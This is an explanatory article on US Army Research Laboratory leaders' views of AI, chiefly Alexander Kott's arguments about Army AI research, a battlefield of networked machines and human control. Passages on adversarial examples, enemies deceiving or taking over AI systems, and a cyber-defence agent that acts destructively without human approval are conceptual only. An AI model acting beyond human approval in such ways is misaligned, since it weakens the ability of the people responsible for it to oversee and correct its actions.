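# Directors and chief scientists of the US Army Research Laboratory and their views on AI

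## The laboratory, its directors and its chief scientists

The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) is the Army's only laboratory for fundamental research, which seeks new scientific knowledge rather than a finished product. Its headquarters are in Adelphi, Maryland, and it has a second large campus at Aberdeen Proving Ground in the same state. In 2017 it had about 2,000 military and civilian employees and annual revenue above $1.8 billion, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces new Army Research Laboratory director* (2017). Its work ranges from armour and explosives to biology, quantum physics and artificial intelligence (AI). The director, who runs the laboratory, and the chief scientist, who advises on its science, speak for that work in public. Several directors and chief scientists have talked about AI and its place in future ground warfare. Alexander Kott, chief scientist from 2017,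 has done so far more than the others.

Much of that talk concerns autonomy, which Kott defined in 2018 as a system's ability to perform highly variable tasks with limited human supervision. This excludes a machine that repeats one fixed motion all day, because its task never varies, and a remotely driven vehicle, because a person steers it throughout. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a system improves through data or experience, without a programmer writing instructions for each case. It overlaps only partly with autonomy, since a robot can cross a field using hand-written rules, and an image classifier can learn from a million photographs without ever acting on anything. Human-agent teaming means soldiers working with robots or software agents that have some autonomy. A soldier who sends a robot to search a building and changes plans when it reports back is closer to working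 with a teammate than one who simply operates it by joystick.

### Structure and chain of command

ARL opened on 2 October 1992. The Army abolished its Laboratory Command and formed most of ARL from the command's seven laboratories. One of them, the Ballistic Research Laboratory, had commissioned ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Another, the Human Engineering Laboratory, had studied robotics and how soldiers use machines. The Army first planned to put a major general in command, with a civilian technical director alongside, but settled on a civilian director with a military deputy. Civilians have led ARL ever since.

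ARL's own scientists work in the Army Research Directorate, while the Army Research Office, in North Carolina, funds basic research at universities and companies. The Army Research Laboratory's *Who We Are* lists these two and a third directorate, which handles budgets, partnerships and laboratory operations. The Army founded the Army Research Office in 1951, and ARL absorbed it in 1998. The office has a staff of little more than 100, according to the U.S. Army's *DEVCOM ARL Army Research Office director retires after more than 30 years*, and they set a national research agenda that outside scientists carry out. A director who wants more work on AI can therefore assign ARL's own staff to it, but can only offer university researchers funding to do it.

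The Army Research Laboratory's home page of November 2026 lists eleven research competencies, and AI is not one of them. The closest are military information sciences, humans in complex systems, and the competency that combines networks, cyber and computing. The others include terminal effects (what happens when a weapon strikes its target), energy sciences and extreme materials, so ARL's director is responsible for much besides AI.

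The commands above ARL have changed several times. At first ARL reported directly to Army Materiel Command, which handles the Army's equipment and supplies. In 2004 the Army placed a research and engineering command, RDECOM, between the two. In 2018 it created Army Futures Command to put modernisation under a single command. In February 2019 the Army moved RDECOM into Futures Command and renamed that command the Combat Capabilities Development Command, abbreviated since 2020 to DEVCOM. Futures Command lasted until 2 October 2025. ARL is now part of DEVCOM, which is under the Futures and Concepts Command, a part of the Transformation and Training Command.

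A director thus sets priorities under three higher headquarters. When Kimberly Ploskonka, the current acting director, first addressed the staff in June 2026, she made it her goal that ARL's research should support the Army Transformation Initiative, an Army-wide reform programme (Army Research Laboratory, 2026).

### What each office does

The director is responsible for setting and executing the research agenda, according to *Dr. Patrick Baker*, a profile published by the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. The agenda covers both in-house programmes and university grants. The director belongs to the Senior Executive Service, whose members are the civilian counterparts of generals.

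The chief scientist has narrower duties and does not run the laboratory. Army Research Laboratory's *Army selects senior research scientist for cyber resiliency* (2020) lists Kott's duties as leading the development of technical strategy, maintaining the quality of the research, and representing the Army to scientists outside it. Kott also chaired a council of more than 40 senior Army scientists.

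Joseph Mait became chief scientist in December 2013, after the director picked him, and described the job as helping to fulfil the director's vision. In Brady (2013), *Mait named chief scientist of Army Research Laboratory*, he also spoke of being an advocate for the laboratory to the Army and for the staff to the director. Outsiders sometimes confuse the two offices. The trade site optics.org headlined its report of the appointment *Optics expert chosen to head up US Army research lab* (2013), although Thomas Russell headed the laboratory at the time.

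A chief scientist's forecast therefore does not commit any money or staff. It may still enter the technical strategy, which the chief scientist drafts as part of the job, but only if the director accepts it.

### The directors

| Director | In office | Background |
|---|---|---|
| John Lyons | September 1993 – December 1998 | Head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Robert Whalin | December 1998 – March 2003 | Physics and oceanography; head of an Army engineering research station |
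| John Miller | March 2003 – June 2012 | Longest-serving director, at about nine years |
| John Pellegrino (acting) | July 2012 – March 2013 | Computing and network research |
| Thomas Russell | March 2013 – April 2016 | Chemistry of explosives; head of the Air Force's basic research office |
| Philip Perconti | Acting from April 2016; director June 2017 – November 2019 | Electrical engineering; night vision and other sensors |
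| Patrick Baker | December 2019 – 1 October 2025 | Ballistics and armour |
| Eric Moore (acting) | October 2025 – June 2026 | Neurophysiology; chemical and biological defence |
| Kimberly Ploskonka (acting) | From 15 June 2026 | Chemical engineering; tactical communications; research management |

Richard Vitali was acting director for the first year, before Lyons arrived. (ARL's booklet *ARL Fellows 2010* (2010) puts Lyons's start in October 1993, a month later than other accounts.) In 1994 Lyons began the Federated Laboratory, on the premise that private industry had overtaken the military in information technology. ARL set up joint research groups with companies and universities to work on sensors, telecommunications and displays. At any one time about a fifth of the partners' technical staff worked at ARL, and a similar number of ARL's staff worked in the partners' laboratories. The scheme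 ended in 2001. AI later raised the same question of what an army should research for itself when industry is ahead.

During Miller's years, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan pulled ARL away from long-term science and towards urgent fixes, above all better armour for vehicles. Two of its later leaders, Baker and Scott Schoenfeld, made their names in that work. Schoenfeld, who later became chief scientist, recalled "almost a decade of very high intensity armor developments" in the Army Research Laboratory's *DEVCOM ARL Chief Scientist celebrates 30 years of service on retirement* (2025).

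Russell came to ARL from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. According to the U.S. Air Force, his own research was in energetic materials and the physics and chemistry of detonation. In April 2016 the Army lent him to the Pentagon for four to six months, and he told his staff that he intended to come back and finish the changes he had started, the Army Research Laboratory (2016) reported. He never returned as director. Perconti was acting director for fourteen months before the Army made him director. Both men therefore led ARL for part of 2016, the year it named its nine Essential Research Areas, which included AI and machine learning.

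Russell's temporary job was deputy assistant secretary of the Army for research and technology, the official who oversees all of the Army's research. In 2016 the job covered 16 laboratories and engineering centres, more than 12,000 scientists and engineers, and over $2 billion a year. Russell said the person in the post "sits in the budget meetings and defends the programs". He kept the post, and a biography in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) says his portfolio ranged from basic research to prototypes of whole systems.

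Perconti followed him into the same office in November 2019. Its holder is also the Army's chief scientist, a title easily confused with chief scientist of ARL, a much more junior position. Perconti made clear that he would keep watching his old laboratory. "You will feel pressure from me if I see you going backwards," he told the staff at his farewell, as quoted in Army Research Laboratory's *Army selects lab director for senior Pentagon role* (2019). Both men therefore kept influence over ARL's research after they left, which makes it harder to tell which of their decisions they made as director.

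Baker started as a student trainee at the Ballistic Research Laboratory in 1984. Army Research Laboratory's *Army announces new research laboratory director* (2019) calls him the seventh director, although the Army had introduced Perconti as the fifth. Not counting acting directors, Baker was the sixth. Only temporary directors have held the post since he retired. Moore came from DEVCOM headquarters, where he was deputy to the commanding general, and returned there in June 2026. Ploskonka came from ARL's business directorate. On 12 November 2026, more than thirteen months after Baker retired, the latest news on ARL's home page included no permanent appointment.

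None of the directors made a career in AI research. Pellegrino, who held the post for eight months, came closest, with a background in computing and networks.

### The chief scientists

| Chief scientist | In office | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Mait | From December 2013 | Optics and sensors |
| Alexander Kott | 2017 – 2023 | AI, networks and cyber defence |
| Scott Schoenfeld | 2023 – September 2025 | Terminal ballistics and armour |
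| Dimitra Stratis-Cullum | In office by mid-2026 | Chemistry, biomaterials and synthetic biology |

Kott is the exception in this list. He earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Pittsburgh in 1989 for work on using AI to invent complex systems. He later managed programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and led ARL's network science division. When the Army gave him a second post in March 2020, as its senior research scientist for cyber resilience, Baker singled out his expertise in AI and cybersecurity. The Army had fewer than 50 such scientists, who ranked with generals. Kott held both jobs at once, and a 2022 ARL organisation chart shows them as a single position.

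Mait also had some acquaintance with the subject, having led ARL's programme on micro-autonomous systems for six years. He called this an "unexpected sojourn" for an optics specialist.

Schoenfeld had a doctorate in applied mechanics and spent thirty years at ARL working on projectiles and armour. Stratis-Cullum joined ARL in 2002 with a doctorate in chemistry. By 2019 she was managing its synthetic biology programme, which aims to use living systems to make specialised materials for the Army, according to Government Executive's *Dr. Dimitra Stratis-Cullum* (2019). ARL's list of its leaders names her as chief scientist alongside Moore as acting director. She must have taken over after Schoenfeld retired at the end of September 2025, and probably before Moore left the following June.

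The post of chief scientist thus passed from an AI specialist to an armour specialist in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT had brought AI to general attention. That alone may explain why the chief scientists' public record on AI comes mostly from Kott. The change does not show that ARL's work on AI shrank, since the chief scientist does not decide how much AI work the laboratory does.

### Official and personal statements

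A director who testifies to Congress gives an official position. The testimony is good evidence of what the Army was prepared to defend to the legislators who vote on its budget, but much weaker evidence of what the director privately expected of AI.

Most of the remaining record consists of articles by ARL's public affairs office, which writes on behalf of the institution. These articles are usually reliable on names and dates, although the headlines about Moore and Ploskonka called each a "new director" and only the text below said "acting". Their claims about achievements need more caution. Army Research Laboratory's *DEVCOM ARL director retires, recognized for decades of service* (2025) credits Baker's tenure with significant milestones in autonomous systems and other fields, but names none of them. In Army Research Laboratory's *New director takes helm of Army’s research lab* (2025),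 Moore said that the world was only now adapting to AI, whereas the laboratory had invested in it decades earlier. This is plausible, given the age of Army robotics research, but he cited no programme, date or sum. Such remarks show how ARL's leaders wanted people to see the laboratory, but evidence that a director changed its research would have to come from budgets, programmes and published results.

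Kott opened a 2019 talk by saying that the views in it were his own. It therefore can't be cited as Army policy, but it is a better guide to what he thought than a statement that others had drafted or approved.

The date of a remark matters as much as its setting, because these people changed jobs. Perconti spoke as acting director in 2016, as director in 2018 and as a Pentagon official in 2020. Kott was a division chief before he became chief scientist. His publications since he left that office in 2023 do not carry its authority.

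## The case for Army AI research separate from industry's

In *The artificial becomes real*, Kott (2018) raised and answered the objection that an army spending far less on AI than private companies do could simply wait and buy their products. He was ARL's chief scientist at the time, and he wrote without a disclaimer in *Army AL&T*, the Army's acquisition magazine. The article is therefore close to an official statement, though he signed it and the argument is his own.

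### Kott's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies invest more in AI than the Army does by two to three orders of magnitude, that is, by a factor of between a hundred and a thousand.
2. The Army should use industry's products wherever they fit and adapt them where they nearly fit.
3. Some Army problems have no commercial market, so companies will not work on them.
4. Those problems also differ in kind from the ones companies do work on, so commercial products will not solve them by accident.

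Kott concluded that the Army must do some AI research itself. This conclusion depends on both the claim about markets and the claim about science. If companies had no interest in military convoys but made software for other customers that could also drive a convoy, the Army could buy that software. If the science were different but companies saw money in it, they would do the research and the Army could buy the result.

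Army scientists were already using a lot of commercial technology in 2018. They ran experiments on PackBot, a small ground robot made by iRobot, and used the open-source Robot Operating System, Google's TensorFlow software for machine learning and Nvidia's graphics processors. ARL also drew on university research through alliances it funded and Open Campus, its policy of exchanging researchers with outside institutions. Kott added that industry had also benefited from government funding, which had paid for much of the early work behind question-answering systems, deep learning and self-driving cars before industry saw a return and took over.

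He gave three examples of problems without a market: convoys that drive themselves off-road under threat of attack, robots that scout or breach obstacles alongside soldiers, and AI that analyses military intelligence. He wrote that companies were "not yet" very interested in these because consumer markets paid better. That may change, since by his own account industry tends to come in later.

The article mostly details how the Army's problems differ in kind from industry's. A self-driving car relies on marked lanes, traffic rules and other drivers who mostly obey them, all of which a bombed city lacks. Commercial machine learning had succeeded with very large, accurate, labelled data sets and plenty of time for training. An Army system might have to learn about a new enemy weapon during battle from only a few sightings, which it couldn't trust because the enemy wants to mislead it. A single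 decoy that would hardly matter among ten thousand pictures of tanks may determine what the system learns when it has only three.

Commercial AI could use data centres, but equipment at the tactical edge, the forward part of the battlefield, has to be light and use little power. It also can't rely on a distant computer, because an enemy will interfere with the network. Kott also thought commercial systems were poor at conversation. IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri could answer a clear question from a large and stable body of facts, but they could not sustain a dialogue in which a soldier and a machine developed a shared understanding of the situation and each other's intentions.

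Kott cited some early results. ARL was working on small ground robots that learned whether the ground was wet, slippery or sandy and adjusted their turns and speed to suit. University partners had built a small rotorcraft that flew through unfamiliar, cluttered rooms, continually learning from its camera how likely it was to hit something. Both machines had to learn as they moved, as Kott said the Army needed, but neither faced an enemy trying to deceive it.

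### The spending figures

Kott put worldwide commercial investment in AI, including autonomy, at between $20 billion and $50 billion a year. If Army spending was two to three orders of magnitude lower, it was between $20 million and $500 million. The Army's whole research and technology budget was a little over $2 billion a year in 2016, so AI might have taken anywhere from 1 per cent to a quarter of it. The low figure would pay for a few programmes, while the high one would make AI one of the Army's main research subjects. The estimate is precise enough to show that industry spent vastly more, but not to show how seriously the Army took AI.

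The commercial figure has since grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025. The same series gives $33.8 billion for 2016 and $53.7 billion for 2017, close to Kott's range, so the comparison over time is reasonable. The series counts money flowing into AI companies through private funding, share offerings, minority stakes and takeovers. It does not measure research spending, since a takeover can add billions to the total without funding any research.

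The Army's spending on AI research is harder to measure. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists three Army research lines named for AI and machine learning, which together came to $52.0 million in fiscal 2025 and $68.2 million in fiscal 2026. Those lines leave out a good deal of related work. HigherGov's budget database entry *Defense Research Sciences* describes research on autonomous vehicles and human-robot teams under a different line. Yet another line funds alliances of the sort Kott described. It received $57.7 million in 2025, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning* (2025), though not all of that goes to AI. A safe upper limit is the $3.30 billion the Army spent on all basic research, applied research and advanced technology development in 2025.

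| | Commercial AI investment | Army spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott's estimate, 2018 | $20–50 billion | $20–500 million (implied) | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2025, Army lines named for AI only | $581.7 billion | $52.0 million | about 11,000 |
| 2025, all Army science and technology | $581.7 billion | $3.30 billion | about 180 |

The true ratio lies between those in the last two rows. The Army would have had to spend about $580 million on AI in 2025, more than a sixth of its science and technology budget, to keep the gap within Kott's three orders of magnitude. The gap has probably widened, so Kott's first premise is stronger than when he wrote it.

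None of these sums is ARL's AI budget. According to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, which is separate from ARL, manages the applied research line and coordinates the basic research line.

### When to use AI at all

Kott argued for Army AI research, but he was not enthusiastic about using AI everywhere. On 12 December 2018, he spoke as ARL's chief scientist at a forum on AI in government in Arlington, Virginia (GovEvents' *CXO Tech Forum* confirms the year). GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Not Magic Pixie Dust* describes his warning that nobody can sprinkle AI on a problem and expect it to go away. The remarks come from a trade outlet's report and are not Army policy.

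Kott advised organisations to start with their mission and ask which tasks need automating. If an earlier attempt to automate a task had failed, they should find out why, and then what AI would change. He also advised buyers to ask vendors why they call a product AI. Most vendors struggle to answer, he said, because the overwhelming majority of what is inside is ordinary software and statistical analysis. He said a successful solution contained "an ounce of AI inspiration and tons of conventional IT perspiration", and he saw nothing wrong with that if the product worked.

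The Army's research on predictive maintenance, which HigherGov describes, shows what he meant. Before the Army can act on a forecast of when a helicopter part will fail, someone has to extract records from maintenance databases, collect sensor readings, fill in missing entries and feed the forecast into the system the Army uses to plan repairs. The learning algorithm does only one step, and a better one will not help if the records are wrong or the forecast never reaches a mechanic.

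Thomas Russell, by then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for research and technology, went further the same year. The U.S. Army's *Artificial intelligence likely to help shape future battlefield, says Army vice chief* quotes him as saying, "What we call AI now is just good data analytics, it's not AI." How much of this is true depends on how one defines AI. Kott had complained in his January article that people stop calling a technique AI once it works, citing route-finding on a smartphone. By that standard, some of the "conventional" software in a 2018 product would once have counted as AI. Kott's claim about conventional software also rests on his experience of vendors rather than on a count of products. It is still sound advice for a buyer, because most of the work goes into the surrounding software, whatever one calls it.

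Kott returned to the theme at the Defense Systems Summit, again as chief scientist. MeriTalk's *Army Chief Scientist Details Combat AI Considerations* reports four tips for defence organisations:

- Get the focus right by imagining the ideal agent for the mission, and only then look at products. This also makes it harder for one vendor to lock the buyer in.
- Be realistic about how complex the mission is, and about what machine learning cannot yet do.
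- Find out whether the tools can cope with bad data. Millions of noisy, distorted images may contain very little that a soldier can act on.
- Plan for the people who use and train the system. They need at least "a ten percent solution" for understanding what it is doing and correcting it.

Kott said that proper dialogue with a machine was still an unsolved problem at the time, with only workarounds available. A home assistant asked the same question twice in a few minutes would not detect that it had already answered.

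His advice to start from the problem has lasted. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight 'Problem-First' Approach to AI Development*, Major Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the Marine Corps, described defining the problem first and trying simple non-AI methods before machine learning.

Kott nevertheless considered AI important. In December 2018 he called it revolutionary and possibly the first technology to help people with thinking itself, but warned that overselling it could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. He did not believe that AI would destroy the world. In his January article, he mentioned that Stephen Hawking and others had warned of human extinction, and marvelled that people could feel so strongly about "what is, after all, merely software".

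### The premises in 2025 and 2026

The Army now depends on industry's AI far more than it did in 2018. Its priority programme for command and control aims to exploit rapid commercial progress, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 19 May 2026 that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million members had used its generative AI tools (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*).

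The hearing also showed that suppliers can restrict how the military uses their AI, a difficulty Kott had not considered. Michael said that the department's contract with Anthropic, until recently its only supplier of such models for classified networks, ruled out weapons development, battlefield management and some kinds of targeting. The department had declared the company a supply chain risk and signed agreements with seven others, which accepted all lawful uses. Several senators attacked the decision, and one pressed to see the contract, which was not public. The commercial products in Kott's article were mostly hardware and open-source software, which a supplier cannot easily restrict after delivery. Suppliers' terms give the Army a new reason to want its own AI, but the department responded by finding more suppliers.

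Kott's claim about dialogue has held up worst. Commercial chatbots now keep track of long conversations and revise their answers when a user corrects them. ARL's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (April 2025) reported that its researchers had combined generative AI with robots that assess battle damage, so that soldiers could talk to the robots in ordinary language and receive reports the same way. Phil Osteen, a lead researcher, described real-time exchanges in both directions. The article gives no error rates or trial results, so it is evidence that ARL built such a system, but not that soldiers could rely on it. Kott had also wanted soldier and machine to share an understanding of the mission, which a robot can lack even when its reports are fluent.

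His contrast between learning from millions of examples and learning from a few has weakened too. A general-purpose model already trained on vast amounts of text and images can often learn a new task from a few examples. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research* describes Army-funded research on adapting such models to military subjects. The models help most when the new task resembles something in their training, so they may help less with a weapon that an enemy has kept hidden.

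Deception remains a problem, and quick learning may make it worse, since a model that learns from three sightings can also learn from three decoys. The Army evidently considers the problem unsolved. According to HigherGov, its applied programme planned a new project for fiscal 2026 on countering adversarial threats to AI. Its basic research includes ways to attack and defend AI systems.

The Army also still faces limits on power and communications. The most capable models run in data centres, which a unit cannot reach when an enemy jams its radios. Smaller models can run on a vehicle's own computer, usually with some loss of ability. Commercial progress reduces that loss, but jamming will still cut units off from data centres.

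Ethan Stump, an autonomy scientist at ARL, recently defended the claim as it applies to terrain. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (April 2026), he said that much commercial autonomy software relies on assumptions that often fail for the Army, such as the existence of roads. His support is not independent, since he and Kott had already written in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019), a chapter on Kott's "Internet of Battle Things", that AI at the time did not yet meet the battlefield's demands well. But his point is specific and easy to believe, because a company that sells robotaxis has little reason to develop off-road driving.

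The same article undermines the claim that nobody will sell the Army such software. In 2018 ARL invited Byron Boots, a university researcher who was using machine learning to drive small radio-controlled cars, to work on military vehicles. In 2022 Boots co-founded Overland AI, which develops self-driving systems for defence. He credited ARL with setting difficult off-road problems and paying for exploratory research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency with turning that research into a working prototype. This is the sequence Kott described in 2018, with public money first and companies later. It supports his case for the original research, but the Army now has a company to buy from. Larger firms have also built their businesses around military customers. An Air Force official told the Senate hearing that Anduril was worth about $61 billion and Shield AI about $12 billion.

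In *Reviewing Department of War Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, written testimony for the May hearing, Manning (2026) told senators that there would always be technologies "with no commercial applications" in which the Army must invest. Chris Manning is the Army's research chief, a post that Russell and Philip Perconti held before him, so his testimony makes Kott's premise official. But he named autonomy, along with command, control and communications, as an area where the Army should use commercial investment. Long-range weapons and ways of disrupting an enemy's command and surveillance were to get more of the Army's own money. Autonomy had supplied most of Kott's examples in 2018, so Manning no longer applied the principle to its main case. At the hearing, he acknowledged that the Army "took risk" by doing this.

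The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut Army basic research from $554 million to $396 million and contains no money for any of the three budget lines named for AI. The Department of War gives no reason, and the Army may have moved the work elsewhere. Congress may also restore the funding. For 2026, the Army asked for $7.0 million for basic AI research and received $17.0 million. If Congress does not restore it, research on deception and jamming, where Kott's case for separate Army research is now strongest, will have to compete for money under other budget lines.

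## Kott's picture of a battlefield of intelligent machines

Since 2015, Kott had been describing the battlefield that he thought commercial AI could not handle. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) gave it a name adapted from the "Internet of Things", the commercial term for everyday devices with computers and network connections. The Internet of Battle Things is a network of sensors, munitions, devices worn by soldiers, vehicles and robots that share information and coordinate with one another and with people. The three scientists expected it to dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years, or about 2036 to 2046.

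As chief scientist, Kott developed the idea in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018) and in the 2019 chapter with Ethan Stump. The 2016 article and the chapter both carry disclaimers, so this picture is Kott's own view rather than an Army plan.

Most of the devices would resemble things armies already had, such as ground sensors, drones and guided missiles, but there would be far more of them. Kott thought it reasonable to expect a million per square kilometre in a large city, or one per square metre. Most would belong to civilians, since one apartment building can contain thousands, and some would belong to the enemy. After arriving, a brigade would have to work out which devices it could use or trust.

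### What the machines would have to do

So many devices would produce far more information than soldiers could absorb. Scientists at the ARL planning meeting behind the 2016 article guessed that the network would have to compress its data by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, roughly from a petabyte to one byte. Each device would filter its own data, and layers of software "brokers" would combine what was left and pass on only what a soldier needed. Kott and colleagues conceded that these layers would make the underlying data harder to find.

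The machines would also have to divide up work without a central controller, because jamming would cut them off from one. Kott and Stump described a method from research on swarms. If a task needs 20 robots out of 100, each one joins with a probability of one in five. About 20 join without anyone assigning them or keeping a list, and the method still works after some robots have been destroyed.

Kott wrote in most detail about how the network would defend itself. He assumed that enemy malware would get in, that jamming would stop distant experts from helping, and that soldiers nearby would have neither the time nor the skill to deal with it. Each device would therefore carry a software agent of a kind that did not exist in 2018. The agent would look for malware, hide from it, and delete or isolate it, and it would have to learn because the malware keeps changing. It could copy itself to another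 friendly computer only under exceptional, specified conditions.

An intelligent enemy makes all of this harder because it can exploit the learning. Suppose the enemy sends empty trucks down the same road every night until the software treats them as normal. If the trucks carry troops one night, no alarm sounds. Kott and his co-authors called learning a "double-edged sword" for this reason. They hoped that a dense network would help, since it is hard to fool many different kinds of sensor consistently. A camera might miss the troops while a ground sensor registers the extra weight.

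Machine learning at the time was not ready for such conditions. Kott and Stump compared ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress in deep learning, with what a robot sees in a ruined street. An ImageNet picture has a label and one main subject, while the robot's video is unlabelled and mostly rubble, and the important object may be half hidden. They also pointed to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that cause a trained model to misidentify it. By 2017 researchers had shown that these attacks worked on physical objects, required no inside knowledge of the model, and were very hard to detect.

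Kott and Stump proposed checking each model against other models and other types of data. For quick learning, they looked to domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained in one setting to work in another, and to meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it needs few examples to learn a new one.

### The Hudson Institute talk

Kott gave the most dramatic version of this picture on 30 May 2019, on a panel about data and cloud computing at the tactical edge. The transcript is *The Future of Warfare* (2019), from the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. After saying that the views were his own, he told the audience they were living through an upheaval comparable to the invention of agriculture. He said that "artificially intelligent beings" were invading the human world as a new species, and that smartphones were an early form of them.

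Kott expected long-range munitions that find their own targets to make bases in the rear as dangerous as the front, perhaps more so. Links to distant data centres would fail, so the data had to be at the front. Instead of a cloud, he wanted a "fog", in which pieces of data would move constantly among many small devices, making them hard for an enemy to catch or interpret. "Small and many" would beat "big and few" because it would survive better. Forces should also avoid standardising on one type of device, since one piece of malware could then disable every device.

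The fog has to transmit data, which conflicts somewhat with Kott's point that units must learn to keep quiet because a strong radio signal attracts artillery fire. He proposed using many weak, short-range signals, which are harder to detect than one strong one, but he gave no figures for how much data such a network could carry.

Kott expected humans to gradually become a minority of the force, with munitions and software fighting enemy munitions and software. He thought traditional command and control would end, because nobody knew how to command a force of several "species" whose aims humans sometimes could not understand.

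Neither of the other speakers disputed this forecast. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, replied that the armed forces also had to get AI right in logistics, maintenance and management, on which the front depends. Later she listed practical limits on computing at the front. Raw video uses a lot of bandwidth, and servers need electricity that a deployed force may not have. Commanders must therefore choose which data to collect and process as much of it as possible on the devices themselves.

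Colonel Jeff Kojac of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center described AI as a "fourth actor" in war, alongside the government, the military and the public. He welcomed having fewer people on the battlefield but said the battlefield would stay lethal for those who remained. He insisted on cloud computing at the front, because algorithms need huge amounts of data to adapt during a fight. Kott told a questioner that ARL was working on the opposite approach, in which a machine learns from a few examples, a human demonstration or occasional criticism. He declined to predict when it would be practical. He partly accepted the case for the cloud, and said he expected a mix of distant data centres, conventional servers in the theatre of war and dispersed fog computing.

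Another member of the audience asked whether some parts of life should be closed to AI. Kott said that perhaps some kinds of technology should not be allowed in some areas, but that attempts to stop technologies had generally failed unless the reasons were overpowering. He said he wished he had a good answer.

### Whether people could control it

In January 2018 Kott had written of machines acting "with appropriate human oversight". The Hudson talk is compatible with that if oversight means reserving certain decisions for people rather than directing every move. Kott took this view in his 2018 paper, where he wrote that direct control would become impossible or would shrink to decisions about whether to take a specific destructive action. A robot would choose its own route, but a soldier would decide whether it fired. Kott was more emphatic when interviewed as chief scientist for *AI Will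 Reboot the Army's Battlefield*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications. He said that humans would select the targets for intelligent munitions and that the machines would always work with humans "under their control".

Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, had already suggested how to divide the decisions between people and machines. They compared the two at each task of a military headquarters. They expected machines to be better at sifting large amounts of data and changing a plan quickly, and people to be better at negotiating, inferring unstated wishes and spotting an unconventional opportunity. They argued that an army should give each decision to whichever person or machine is competent to make it, has the necessary information and can work with the others involved. Under this scheme, much of the work of command happens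 before the fighting, when someone chooses which decisions the machines may make.

Kott made an exception for cyber defence to the rule that people must approve destructive action. He wrote that people would often be unable to control the defensive agent because communications would be down. The agent could delete software without human approval, and might disable the vehicle it was protecting. He accepted that risk because malware left in place could also get people killed. Humans would still write the agent's rules, and it could take destructive action only on the computer it ran on.

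In Kott's picture, human control of weapons also depends on his assumption that the combatants would comply with a ban on offensive weapons beyond "meaningful human control". He added that nobody could predict what other countries would decide. No treaty imposes such a ban. If an enemy gained speed by letting its munitions choose targets, an army that required human approval would be under pressure to drop that requirement.

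The deeper difficulty is how little a soldier may know when approving an attack. In Kott's account, people and machines remain largely opaque to each other, and the machines' information may include enemy deceptions. A soldier who authorises a strike from a machine-compiled map is mostly judging the machines' summary. The two statements are therefore formally consistent, but human oversight becomes less useful as people understand less.

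In the Hudson talk, Kott called AI systems "frighteningly vulnerable" to cyberattack, electronic warfare and deception, and warned that an enemy could take them over and turn them on their owners. He also asked who would own the allegiance of devices mostly made abroad. Kott and Alberts had noted that soldiers would find it hard to trust a machine as they would a person when an intruder may have altered what it perceives. But Kott and his 2016 co-authors noted that soldiers who wrongly suspect their network will make poor use of it. As a remedy, they proposed having so many devices that a unit could simply disconnect any it suspected.

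Kott was more optimistic about numbers in March 2020, in *Intelligent Battlefield of the Future with Dr. Alexander Kott*, an episode of the Army podcast The Convergence. According to the show notes, he argued that complexity can be an advantage because an army can hide in it.

### "Species" and "merely software"

The talk of an invading species is hard to reconcile with Kott's January 2018 remark that AI is "merely software", or with his stated belief that it would not destroy the world. He had not changed his mind in between, since he and Alberts called humans one "specie of intelligent entities" in December 2017, a month before the "merely software" article, and he used similar language in several later pieces.

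Kott most likely meant different things by "merely software" and "species." He used the first to answer people who feared human extinction, and the second to tell officers to plan for machines that make decisions and to stop thinking of them only as equipment. He counted smartphones as early members of the species, so he can't have been claiming much about their minds. Before turning to tactics at Hudson, he joked that he had scared the audience enough. The merits of his advice on dispersed data and varied equipment don't depend on whether he called the machines a species or software. Still, at the end of the session he admitted that he did not know where the "beings" would take humanity, which was less confident than his earlier dismissal of the danger.

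### How accurate such forecasts have been

Kott had also studied how well people predict military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare made in the 1990s, nearly all for the year 2020. They took the forecasts from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer, and left out statements too vague to judge.

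Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each judged only subjects they knew, and together they made 637 assessments. A statement counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had the system it described on sale, in at least experimental use, or complete and proven in tests. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

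The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 scored at least a half and 59 scored more than a half. The results varied a good deal by subject:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
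| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

Forecasts about information averaged 0.87 and those about physical effects 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for the Internet of Battle Things, which consists largely of sensors, networks and software. But it also includes robots that must cross rubble, and forecasts about platforms did worse.

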